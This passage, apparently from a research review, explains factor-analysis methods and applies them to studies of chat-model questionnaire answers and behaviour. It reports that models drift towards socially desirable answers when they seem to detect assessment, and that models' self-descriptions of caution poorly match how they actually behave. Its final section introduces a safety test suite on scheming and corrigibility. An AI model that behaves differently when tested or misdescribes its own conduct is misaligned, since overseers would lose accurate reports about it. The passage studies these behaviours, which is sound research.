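Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used another common method, minimum-residual extraction, which picks the loadings that bring the predicted correlations as close as possible to the observed ones. If a researcher uses it to force one factor on the grouped matrix, all six loadings are 0.6, exactly as in the uniform matrix, so a paper that reports the loadings without the residuals would look the same in both cases. The poor fit shows only in the residuals. The predicted correlation is 0.36 for every pair, which is 0.24 too low within behaviours and 0.06 too high between them.

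### How many factors to keep

The oldest rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. The grouped matrix has two eigenvalues of exactly 1.0, so under this rule the number of factors would depend on chance. According to *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, sampling error can push eigenvalues above 1 even when there is no further factor, and the rule regularly keeps too many factors.

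Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for sampling error. The researcher generates many sets of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data and computes the eigenvalues of each set. The researcher then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the mean or 95th percentile of the largest random ones, does the same for the second largest, and so on, keeping factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its random counterpart. A variant shuffles each column of the real data instead, which destroys the correlations but keeps each indicator's distribution of scores.

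Parallel analysis matters most in small samples. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a study of ability benchmarks, reports a second eigenvalue of 1.49 for a set of six benchmarks. The Kaiser criterion would have kept this as a second factor, but parallel analysis rejected it because the 95th percentile for a second eigenvalue across 10,000 shuffles was 1.92. Parallel analysis could not be applied to another set, which had four models and four benchmarks.

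*Risky Business*, a study of factor analysis in survey research, reports that parallel analysis consistently outperforms both the Kaiser criterion and the scree test, in which the researcher looks for a bend in a plot of the eigenvalues. It finds less agreement on whether the cutoff in parallel analysis should be the average or the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues from random data. The 95th percentile is stricter and keeps fewer factors.

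Even so, parallel analysis can give the wrong answer for the grouped matrix. With 50 models and six indicators, random data have a second eigenvalue of about 1.25. The grouped matrix has a second eigenvalue of 1.0, so the method would usually keep one factor where three are needed. More models would not help much, because the random eigenvalues approach 1 from above. With three pairs of indicators, the second eigenvalue is 1 plus the correlation within behaviours minus twice the correlation between them. It exceeds 1 only if the correlation within behaviours is more than double the correlation between them.

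This weakness is specific to the version that uses components. The common-factor version puts estimated communalities on the diagonal of both the real and the random matrices. With the usual starting estimates, the second and third eigenvalues of the grouped matrix are both 0.39, while those of the random matrices shrink towards 0 as the number of models grows. The comparison is close with 50 models, but with a few hundred this version would reliably keep all three factors.

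Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this disagreement with their eight safety benchmarks, where the common-factor version kept three factors and the component version kept two. They used the three-factor solution but described only the presence of at least two factors as robust, which seems right. Choosing between the versions on principle would be hard, since *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* notes that studies have often found the component version more accurate. Reporting both at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

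A very strong factor can also hide weaker ones, an effect that *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls shadowing. The eigenvalues have a fixed total, so a large first one leaves less for the rest. In the grouped matrix, the other five average 0.64, but the method compares them with random eigenvalues that average 1 overall. The paper describes Dobriban and Owen's remedy, deflation, which removes each factor before testing for the next. Shadowing is a particular risk for a study of assistant style, because a strong general factor could hide the group factors.

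Shuffling analysis tends to overcount components when there are far more indicators than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also ran one on 5,055 separate test items from 134 models and found up to 22 components, which they treated as an upper bound for this reason.

In large samples, parallel analysis may keep factors that are real but trivial. *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale* kept a fourth factor with an eigenvalue of 0.36 because this exceeded the random threshold of 0.23. The first factor's eigenvalue was 14.97.

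### Fit indices

Researchers can also fit models with one, two or three factors and compare how well each reproduces the correlations. Most measures of fit start from a statistic called chi-square, which is N − 1 times the discrepancy between the observed and predicted matrices, where N is the number of models tested. The two most common are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

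RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of correlations minus the number of loadings and other quantities the model estimates. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model with no factors, in which all correlations are zero. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom. A value of 0 means a perfect fit, and researchers conventionally accept values up to 0.06. CFI is the share of the baseline model's misfit that the factors remove, and researchers usually require at least 0.95.

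The one-factor model has nine degrees of freedom, since there are 15 correlations and six loadings. Ignoring sampling error, it fits the uniform matrix perfectly (RMSEA 0, CFI 1) but clearly fails on the grouped matrix (RMSEA 0.24, CFI 0.70). The fit indices therefore distinguish two matrices that the first component could not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data resemble the grouped case, because one factor explains 47% of the variance but has an RMSEA of 0.32.

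The indices are less dependable when loadings are low. In *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013) constructed 120 correlation matrices, each with a general factor and several group factors, and fitted a one-factor model to each. One set had nine indicators in three groups, and each indicator loaded equally on the general factor and on its group factor.

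| Size of every loading | RMSEA | CFI | Estimate of a true coefficient of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The group factors are exactly as important as the general factor in every row, but RMSEA ranges from a clear pass to a severe failure because weaker correlations leave less for the model to misfit. The estimated effect of the general factor on an outcome, shown in the last column, is 10% too low in every row, so the fit indices are a poor guide to how much the wrong model biases that estimate. The same bias would affect an estimate of how strongly a factor relates to post-training.

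Small samples also make it harder to reject a one-factor model that is wrong. With 24 independent chat models, chi-square for one factor on the grouped matrix would average about 21, and the threshold for rejection is 16.9. In a substantial minority of samples, chi-square would fall below that threshold and the test would not reject the one-factor model.

### Rotation

Extraction determines how much variance a set of factors explains together, but not how much each one explains. Any rotation of the factors predicts the same correlations, so it fits the data equally well. Researchers rotate the factors to make the loadings easier to interpret, usually aiming for each indicator to load highly on one factor and close to zero on the others.

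Varimax, the most common rotation, does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated. Oblique rotations, such as oblimin, let the factors correlate. The table gives the loadings of any one indicator in the grouped matrix after each type of rotation, and under a third arrangement that includes a general factor.

| Arrangement | General factor | Own behaviour | Each other behaviour | Correlation between factors |
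|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | None | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | None | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 |
| General and group factors | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

All three arrangements reproduce the grouped matrix exactly, but the varimax solution looks like three independent behaviours, each with 20% of the variance. The general factor is still present as loadings of 0.18 spread across the columns, but many papers omit loadings below 0.3 from their tables. As Digman puts it, varimax imposes independence between factors rather than discovering it.

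Uncorrelated factors after a varimax rotation are not evidence against a general factor, because varimax forces the factors to be uncorrelated. This applies to the two action factors that Zhao and colleagues found using varimax. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the analysis with an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate. If the correlations between factors are still near zero, the factors really are independent.

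An oblique solution can also mislead a reader who looks only at the loadings. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that models with several correlated factors may fit acceptably and still obscure a common factor. The only sign of the common factor in the grouped matrix is the correlation of 0.50.

### General and group factors

The third arrangement in the table is a bifactor model. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, describe it as a general factor on which every item loads, plus uncorrelated factors for particular groups of items. Each score then has three parts:

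x_j = g_j η + s_j η_b + ε_j

Here η is the general factor, η_b is the group factor for behaviour b, and g_j and s_j are indicator j's loadings on them. Two caution tests correlate through both the general factor and the caution factor, while a caution test and a hedging test correlate only through the general factor. In the grouped matrix, tests of different behaviours correlate at 0.3, so each general loading is √0.3, or about 0.55. Tests of the same behaviour correlate 0.3 more strongly than that, so the group loadings are also about 0.55.

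The Schmid–Leiman transformation also produces these numbers, starting from the oblique solution. The three oblique factors correlate at 0.50, so each loads √0.50, or 0.71, on a second-order factor. An indicator's general loading is its loading on its own factor times that second-order loading, 0.77 × 0.71 = 0.55. Its group loading is 0.77 × √(1 − 0.50), which is also 0.55.

Revelle and Wilt recommend extracting at least three factors before estimating a second-order factor. Two factors have only one correlation between them, which is not enough to determine two second-order loadings. Three factors have three correlations, which are enough to determine the three loadings but leave none to test whether the second-order factor fits. A model in which three behaviours are correlated therefore fits exactly as well as one in which a general factor explains those correlations, and a study would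 need a fourth behaviour to test between them.

Two measures describe how strong the general factor is. Explained common variance (ECV) is its share of the variance that the factors explain:

ECV = Σg² / (Σg² + Σs²)

Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in models' total scores, summed over all the standardised indicators, that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (Σg)² / (sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

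The entries of both example matrices add up to 16.8, which is the variance of the total score.

| Source of variance in the total score | Grouped matrix | Uniform matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 10.80 | 12.96 |
| Group factors | 3.60 | 0 |
| Specific variance and noise | 2.40 | 3.84 |
| Total | 16.80 | 16.80 |
| Omega hierarchical | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| ECV | 0.50 | 1 |

ECV is the better measure of whether one factor is enough, since it is 1 only when there are no group factors. Omega hierarchical also depends on the number of indicators. Adding a third test of each behaviour to the grouped matrix, with the same correlations, would raise omega hierarchical from 0.64 to 0.68 but leave ECV at 0.50.

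This makes fixed cut-offs awkward to use. When fewer than 80% of the correlations are between groups, Reise and colleagues tentatively suggest treating data as one-dimensional if the ECV is above 0.60 and omega is above 0.70. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* used an ECV of 0.70 and an omega of 0.80 as rough guides. The grouped matrix falls below all of these cut-offs, but the uniform matrix, which one factor fits perfectly, also falls below the omega cut-off of 0.80.

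Estimating the general factor from the loadings on the first unrotated factor overstates its strength, because those loadings include the group factors' share. In the grouped matrix, these loadings are 0.63, which would give an omega of 0.86. Revelle and Wilt show the same error in an example with nine indicators, where this method gives 0.77 and the true value is 0.67.

The eigenvalues, fit indices and ECV do not depend on the signs of the loadings. They would stay the same if both deference tests in the grouped matrix correlated at −0.3 with the tests of caution and hedging, but omega would fall to 0.17 if the total score still counted deference positively. Reversing the deference scores would bring omega back to 0.64. A reader who missed the reversal could then mistake the result for an assistant-style factor.

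### Misleading bifactor models

Bifactor models often fit well even when they are wrong, partly because they are flexible. With nine indicators in three groups, a bifactor model estimates 18 loadings, while a model with three correlated factors estimates nine loadings and three correlations. The extra parameters let the general factor absorb stray correlations unrelated to it. *The preliminary measurement properties of the person-centred community care inventory (PERCCI)* found a CFI of 0.987 for a bifactor model and 0.982 for three correlated factors, but cautions that fit indices tend to favour bifactor models.

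Revelle and Wilt tested the problem with simulated data from samples of 100 to 800. When they specified a general factor in advance and fitted it directly, the estimates were accurate if the true factor was strong. If the true omega was below 0.4, the estimates were too high, and they were well above zero even when the data contained no general factor. The Schmid–Leiman method did better. Most studies of chat models have samples of 100 or fewer, so a weak general factor from a directly fitted bifactor model is especially suspect.

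Clustering by developer can also produce a good fit for the wrong reason. Strauss and Preacher note that researchers often apply ordinary factor models to data that are probably clustered, and that the literature may over-represent bifactor structures. If company policy were the only link between the three behaviours, as in the earlier example of firms with cautious lawyers, pooling all developers' models could still produce exactly the grouped matrix, and a bifactor model would fit it perfectly. Correlating the behaviours within each developer's models would reveal this, if each developer had enough models.

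The supposed general factor may really be a group factor for one behaviour if its loadings are high for that behaviour and near zero for the rest, or if a group factor vanishes once the general factor is added. Reporting ECV and omega alongside the fit indices helps, but *Evaluating bifactor models* says many studies fail to do this.

### Factors with only two indicators

The constructed example also has a weakness, because two indicators per behaviour are too few to determine the group loadings. The correlations between behaviours determine the general loadings. The correlation that remains within each pair, 0.3, must equal the product of the two group loadings. Loadings of 0.55 and 0.55 give this product, but so do 0.40 and 0.75. If all the pairs had unequal loadings like these, the fit would be identical, but ECV would be 0.45.

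The group loadings of 0.55 are therefore correct only if the two in each pair are equal. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) states that a bifactor model can be determined only if each group has at least two indicators, but the example shows that two are not always enough. With three tests of each behaviour, the correlations determine the group loadings as well.

The same difficulty affects ordinary factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report three factors, two of which rest mainly on two benchmarks each. One pair, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, correlates at 0.58, and that correlation alone would fit loadings of 0.76 and 0.76 just as well as loadings of 0.60 and 0.97. A pair may also share something superficial, such as the scoring method these two have in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues concede that they can't cleanly decide between two and three dimensions.

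If the estimated loading for one test in that pair dropped to 0.50, the other would have to be 1.16, and its unique variance would be 1 − 1.16² = −0.35, which is impossible because variance cannot be negative. Statisticians call this a Heywood case, and it often means that a factor has too few indicators or that the researcher has extracted too many factors. Some programs silently set the loading to 1, so a loading of exactly 1 is suspicious too.

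### Replication

Factors from one set of models should reappear in another. The usual measure of agreement is Tucker's congruence. For two columns of loadings, x and y, on the same indicators, it is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

By the convention mentioned earlier, two factors with a congruence of 0.95 or more count as the same factor. Unlike a correlation, congruence does not subtract the average loading, so two columns of all-positive loadings will score highly almost regardless of their pattern. For example, a general factor might have equal loadings in one sample, while in another the caution and deference tests load 0.7 and the hedging tests load only 0.3. The congruence is 0.95, even though the factor explains little of the variation in hedging scores in the second sample.

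Congruence also ignores the overall size of the loadings. The general factors of the grouped and uniform matrices have a congruence of exactly 1, even though the general factor explains half the common variance in the grouped matrix and all of it in the uniform one. Comparing ECV between samples as well would reveal this difference.

Shuffling the items gives a fairer standard for congruence than a fixed cut-off. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. They compared the models' factors with the employees' factors, then calculated how much congruence would arise if the items were shuffled. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. This check has little power for a general factor, because shuffling nearly equal loadings hardly changes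 them. It is more useful for group factors, where it matters which tests load.

The choice of the second sample matters as much as the measure of agreement. Splitting the models at random would put models from the same developer in both halves, so a factor produced by one company's training policy could replicate almost perfectly. A more demanding test is to draw the second sample from developers absent from the first, and to fix the indicators, the number of factors and the rotation before looking at the new scores.

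## Factors found in questionnaire answers

Questionnaires are the easiest way to collect many indicators from many models. The answers are numbers, so nobody has to judge them, and a model can answer hundreds of items quickly. Two studies from 2026 applied factor analysis to such self-reports from dozens of models. One found a single dominant component, and the other retained five factors.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

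Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models questionnaires that psychologists had written for people, covering personality, emotion, thinking style, values, relationships and well-being. Each request contained one item, and the model had to reply with a single number from that questionnaire's scale.

The researchers gave the models every item with each of three prompts. The neutral prompt did not specify who was answering. In the human-simulation prompt, they told the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. In the last prompt, they told it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own workings came closest to the human experience in the item. The main analysis uses the answers to the neutral prompt.

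The researchers first analysed each questionnaire separately and gave every model one score on it, weighting the items by their loadings on the questionnaire's first factor or component. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component above 0.50 in absolute value. Some of the highest correlations were for questionnaires on empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94) and difficulties in managing emotions (0.93).

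The size of the first component alone isn't enough to infer the number of factors, since the first component explained 46.7% of the variance in the earlier example matrices both with one factor and with three. The case for one dominant dimension is stronger here because the second component is much smaller. But the second component is probably more than noise, since the largest component in random data with 50 models and 45 scores would explain only about 8% of the variance.

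The 47.1% is also a share of the variance in the summary scores, not in the answers. The first component of HEXACO, a questionnaire that measures six personality traits in people, accounts for 28.9% of the variance in its items, and the summary score leaves out the rest. If models have a habit that affects all their answers, it will often be the main dimension of each questionnaire. Keeping only that dimension makes the questionnaires look more alike than they are. The sign of each summary score is arbitrary, so these scores can't show whether there is a positive manifold.

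### Inner experience and desirable answers

To find out what the component measures, Plisiecki and colleagues correlated the models' answers to each item with their scores on the component. They then looked for meanings associated with high correlations, using word embeddings, which represent words as points in a space where related words lie close together. Items near words such as "dizziness", "trembling" and "grief" tended to have more positive correlations, while those near words about sponsorship and catering tended to have more negative ones. The fit was weak (r = 0.26).

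Several items about feelings, such as being hurt by criticism, are among the ten with the most negative correlations, which seems to contradict this reading. The answer scale may explain this. Seven of the ten items come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard scale runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", while most questionnaires give agreement the higher number. If the researchers did not reverse the BIS/BAS answers, the negative correlations for those items mean that high-scoring models agreed with them, and the link with inner experience is stronger than it looks.

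The human-simulation prompt provides another test of whether models disagree about an item because only some of them claim inner experience. A model can report what a typical human feels without claiming to feel anything itself, so this kind of disagreement should shrink when all the models answer as a human. For a typical item, the variance of the answers fell by about 61%. One of the sharpest falls was for an item about picturing a remembered scene with closed eyes, where the variance was 13.5 times higher under the neutral prompt. But the fall was just as sharp for some items that have little to do with experience, such as working persistently until a task is finished.

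The researchers then averaged each model's neutral answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement had shrunk more. This average had a correlation of 0.864 with the component. The researchers point out that both scores come from the same answers, which makes the correlation less conclusive than it looks. All the weights are positive, so a model that tended to choose high numbers would get a high average. Repeating the comparison with equal weights would show how much the weighting contributes to the correlation.

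In a more independent test, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how far an item described inner life and how favourably agreement would portray the respondent. For the 289 items with enough answers, the six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variance in the items' correlations with the component. Items about inner life had more positive correlations (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and socially desirable items had more negative ones (−0.41). The other four ratings had no clear additional relationship with the correlations. The 22.1% refers to variation between items, not between models.

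Models with high scores therefore tend to claim feelings and admit to unflattering things, while models with low scores deny feelings and describe themselves favourably. Plisiecki and colleagues call this the Pinocchio dimension. The name fits only the claims about feelings, but social desirability has the larger coefficient. Scores on a questionnaire that psychologists use to detect socially desirable answering also correlated with the component at 0.91.

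Social desirability is a known problem with models' self-reports. Contreras describes earlier work in which models' answers moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the number of items in a conversation grew. The shift was larger in more capable models and seemed to depend on the models detecting that they were being assessed. Putting one item in each request prevents this build-up, but the neutral prompt opens by telling the model that it is completing a psychometric questionnaire, so every model had that information from the first item.

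Claiming inner experience and giving desirable answers are different from caution, deference and hedging. For example, a model can deny having feelings and still help with almost any request. None of the 45 questionnaires measures how often a model refuses requests or qualifies its ordinary answers, so the component is not evidence that caution, deference and hedging are correlated.

Company policy alone is also unlikely to explain the scores, because models from the same company can differ widely. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro differ by 11.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.1 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (5.52 against −7.54). The standard deviation across all 50 models is about 4.6 points, so these gaps are roughly 2.6 and 2.8 standard deviations. If OpenAI and Google each had one policy on how their models should talk about feelings, each company's models would probably have scored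 closer together. The researchers suspect that post-training produces the component but did not test this.

The prompt also affected how the models ranked. When models were told to answer as themselves, the first component still explained 41.3% of the variance, but their ranks on the weighted average described above correlated at only 0.48 with their ranks under the neutral prompt.

### Five factors in items written for language models

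Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong topics for language models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about known differences between models, on 12 topics such as refusing, agreeing with users, hedging, apologising and adding unrequested detail. Each topic had 20 statements, which models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and five scenarios with four possible replies each. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times, in separate conversations.

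The factor analysis used the 240 statements. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but most were small and hard to interpret, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. The comparison did not include a one-factor solution, so the study does not directly test the structural claim, although its results are relevant to it.

| Factor | Items kept | Share of item variance | Self-description of a high-scoring model, according to Contreras |
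|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 8.0% | Adapts to the user, gives structure, engages |
| Deference | 26 | 7.8% | Stays within the request, withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | 5.5% | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious |
| Boldness | 10 | 5.0% | Is original, confident and opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | 4.9% | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help |

The factors account for similar shares of the variance, but this does not rule out a general factor, because the rotation would have spread it across them. The factors were quite stable in refits that left out one developer at a time, with at least 90 of the 100 items staying with their original factor. Verbosity was the least stable. Its congruence fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models, while the congruence for Guardedness fell to 0.81 without Anthropic's three.

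Contreras interprets Responsiveness as a broad "good assistant" factor and links it to the helpful persona that RLHF produces. By that description, it is the closest either study comes to an assistant-style factor. Contreras also says it draws on 11 of the 12 topics, but the 29 remaining items cover seven.

The items do not fit the hypothesis well. A model must deny that it defers to the user's approach when it believes another would work better, and that it agrees with opinions it does not share, to score high on Responsiveness. Deference in this report's sense therefore lowers the "good assistant" score. The factor named Deference mostly measures something else, since a model scores high on it by denying, for example, that it acknowledges errors directly or matches the length of an answer to the question. All 25 models scored below 2 out of 5 on this factor, so they differed only in how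 firmly they endorsed a list of mostly good habits.

The next table shows how many of the items most relevant to caution, deference and hedging loaded on each factor. Contreras wrote 20 statements on each topic and dropped those that did not load clearly on one factor.

| Topic of the statements | Responsiveness | Deference | Guardedness | Boldness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
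| Following instructions or using own judgment | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeing with the user | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hedging | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stating things with certainty | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only refusal has something like its own factor, Guardedness, and 10 of that factor's 16 items come from other topics, such as keeping an impersonal tone. The seven retained hedging items are spread over four factors. Three of them, about adding disclaimers and caveats, are in Verbosity, along with items about offering further help. Statements about certainty went mainly to Responsiveness. In these self-reports, then, hedging does not form a single group factor, let alone part of a general one.

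### How the five factors correlate

Guardedness is nearly independent of the other factors, with correlations of at most 0.09. The remaining factors correlate modestly with each other, at most 0.38 (between Deference and Verbosity). Taken at face value, the correlations slightly support the assistant-style hypothesis, because all ten are positive when Boldness is reversed to measure reluctance to commit, though they average only 0.17.

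The models' actual scores give a different picture. Contreras calculated each score by averaging the items kept for a factor, and on these scores Deference and Guardedness correlate at −0.64. The two results are compatible, because an item could load up to 0.30 on a factor other than its own. Suppose that the two factors, D and G, are uncorrelated, and that every item loads 0.5 on its own factor and −0.2 on the other. Averaging many items removes most of the noise and leaves scores of about

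0.5 D − 0.2 G and 0.5 G − 0.2 D

The two scores each have a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and their covariance is −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20, so they correlate at −0.69. Anyone who uses the published questionnaire will work with scores like these and should expect the strong negative correlation.

The negative correlation may come from the direction of scoring. Contreras worded about half of the original statements in reverse so that a model could not score high on a topic by agreeing with everything, but the selection of items undid this balance. A model scores high on Responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 items and on Deference by disagreeing with all 26. It scores high on Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity by agreeing with every item.

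Some of those items contradict each other. A model raises its Responsiveness score by denying both that it treats instructions as a starting point and that it follows them exactly. It raises its Boldness score by agreeing both that it states things plainly without qualification and that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing, which psychologists call acquiescence, would produce this pattern. In that case, two factors should correlate positively if high scores on both come from the same kind of answer, and negatively if one requires agreement and the other disagreement.

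| Pair | Correlation of rotated factors | Correlation of models' scores | Sign that acquiescence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference and Guardedness | 0.09 | −0.64 | Negative |
| Responsiveness and Boldness | −0.35 | −0.63 | Negative |
| Responsiveness and Deference | 0.19 | 0.43 | Positive |
| Deference and Verbosity | 0.38 | Between −0.28 and 0.28 | Negative |

The three strongest correlations between scores all have the sign that acquiescence would produce. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured acquiescence in 37 models answering as employees, and found that it ranged from 0.54 standard deviations below that of real employees to 1.26 above. Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because on its own it would produce one factor, not five, and the rotated correlation between Deference and Verbosity has the wrong sign. Contreras found differences of at most 0.22 points between items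 worded in opposite directions, but warns that acquiescence may have made the factors look more consistent than they are.

### Self-descriptions against behaviour

Contreras also tested whether the self-descriptions were accurate. The 25 models each answered 20 ordinary user messages five times, giving 2,500 answers. In one message the user planned to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, and in another a novelist wanted a realistic scene about getting a fake driving licence. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the answers except those from their own company's models. The raters considered one statement per factor. The statement for Guardedness was that the AI had held back from fully engaging with the request.

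| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

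Self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09 on average. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because human ratings correlated with AI judges' ratings at 0.51. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, which had the most reliable human ratings. A perfectly accurate self-report could have correlated with them at up to 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 2.0 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above.

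One contrary result comes from the 20 messages that Contreras took from an earlier pool, assigning four to each factor. On the four assigned to Guardedness, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.35, but this is based on a median of seven ratings per model and is not significant after correction for testing five factors. An earlier version of the study also reported a positive correlation for Guardedness across all the messages, but it disappeared once Contreras fixed a scoring error that had combined items running in opposite directions.

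Self-reported Verbosity had the highest correlation with people's ratings, at 0.40, which is 71% of the maximum that the ratings' reliability allowed. But models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer answers (r = 0.12 with word count). People probably noticed unrequested material, such as offers of further help, which correlated with self-reported Verbosity at 0.35.

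Self-reports were also inconsistent across question formats. Models rated statements describing themselves and, in 60 scenarios covering the same 12 topics, chose the reply they would give. Scores from the two formats correlated at −0.07 on average. Each model gave nearly the same answers every time it took the questionnaire, so the statements do measure something stable, but it doesn't carry over to a slightly different kind of question.

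For these reasons, a factor built from self-reports describes how models describe themselves. Even if self-reported caution, deference and hedging formed a perfect general factor, models that refuse more might not defer or hedge more. Likewise, the near-independence of Guardedness in self-reports is poor evidence that refusal is independent of the other behaviours in practice. The same limit applies to the component in Plisiecki and colleagues' data, which has not been checked against behaviour.

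### Agreement with AI judges

Responsiveness is the exception among the comparisons with AI judges. Models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher using only AI judges would have concluded that the "good assistant" factor was a fairly valid measure of behaviour.

Contreras suggests that training may give models a shared standard of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. A preference for long or heavily formatted answers doesn't explain the result, because the correlation rose to 0.67 after adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Length did strongly affect the judges' Verbosity scores, which correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's scores.

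Capability may be another explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest self-reported Responsiveness, and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B and Phi 4 had the lowest. A more capable model might give more specific answers, which the judges rate higher, and be less likely to agree with every statement in a questionnaire, which raises its Responsiveness score. Capability would not explain why people's ratings followed the self-reports so much less closely.

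The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 may also be partly due to chance. Its p-value is 0.04, but this is not corrected for testing five factors, and the check described earlier could not rule out that a single trait underlies all three measurements. The result is a good reason to include human raters in such studies, but it is not yet firm evidence that AI judges share a bias.

### What 25 models can exclude

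Averaged over the five factors, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even moderate accuracy overall. For Guardedness alone, the interval is −0.49 to 0.16, so self-reports of caution are at best weakly related to these ratings. For Verbosity, it is −0.18 to 0.70, so there could be no relation or a strong one. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

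The sample is much less informative about a general factor. If the 25 models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.09 would be compatible with true values from about −0.32 to 0.47. If Guardedness and another factor both loaded 0.6 on a general factor, they would correlate at 0.36, well inside that range. The uncertainty is larger still because four developers supplied 12 of the 25 models. The study can therefore exclude a general factor strong enough to make Guardedness nearly interchangeable with the others, but not a moderate one.

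### One model simulating many people

Other studies report a general factor in models' questionnaire answers, but each row of their data is a simulated person, so the factor does not describe differences between models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each of 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and managerial role. For every profile, the model answered 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change.

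The general factor was too strong in the simulated data, where its share of the common variance was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than among real employees on all four questionnaires. Subscales that are meant to measure different things also overlapped more. In the simulated data, two-thirds of the pairs of subscales correlated too closely to count as separate measures, compared with a third among real employees.

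The researchers propose two explanations. A model may reduce a detailed profile to one overall impression, such as "hardworking", and answer everything to match. It may also reuse a number it gave early in the questionnaire for similar-sounding items, which was possible because all 68 items were in a single prompt. The other two studies gave models one item at a time, which rules out this carry-over.

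These correlations describe how simulated people differ within one model. If every model portrayed managers as good at everything and junior staff as bad at everything, to the same degree, each model's data would contain a very strong general factor even though the models did not differ. The inflated factor is therefore not evidence for or against an assistant style. It does show that a language model's way of answering can make a general factor stronger than the one the questionnaire produces in people. Plisiecki and colleagues' 47.1% has no human benchmark, so it is unclear whether the same effect inflated it.

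## Factors found in safety tests and observed behaviour

In five studies from 2026, researchers recorded what models did instead of asking them to describe themselves. Two teams report a single factor, one rejects a single factor, one finds three factors and one finds six. The teams measured different behaviours and had different standards for what counts as one factor, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

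### A single factor of good conduct

Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. The behaviours fall into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attacks, corrigibility (accepting human correction and control) and scheming (covertly pursuing one's own goals). Many scenarios run over several turns and get progressively harder. In one, a user starts with innocent questions about passwords and ends by asking how to get Google to hand over someone else's account.

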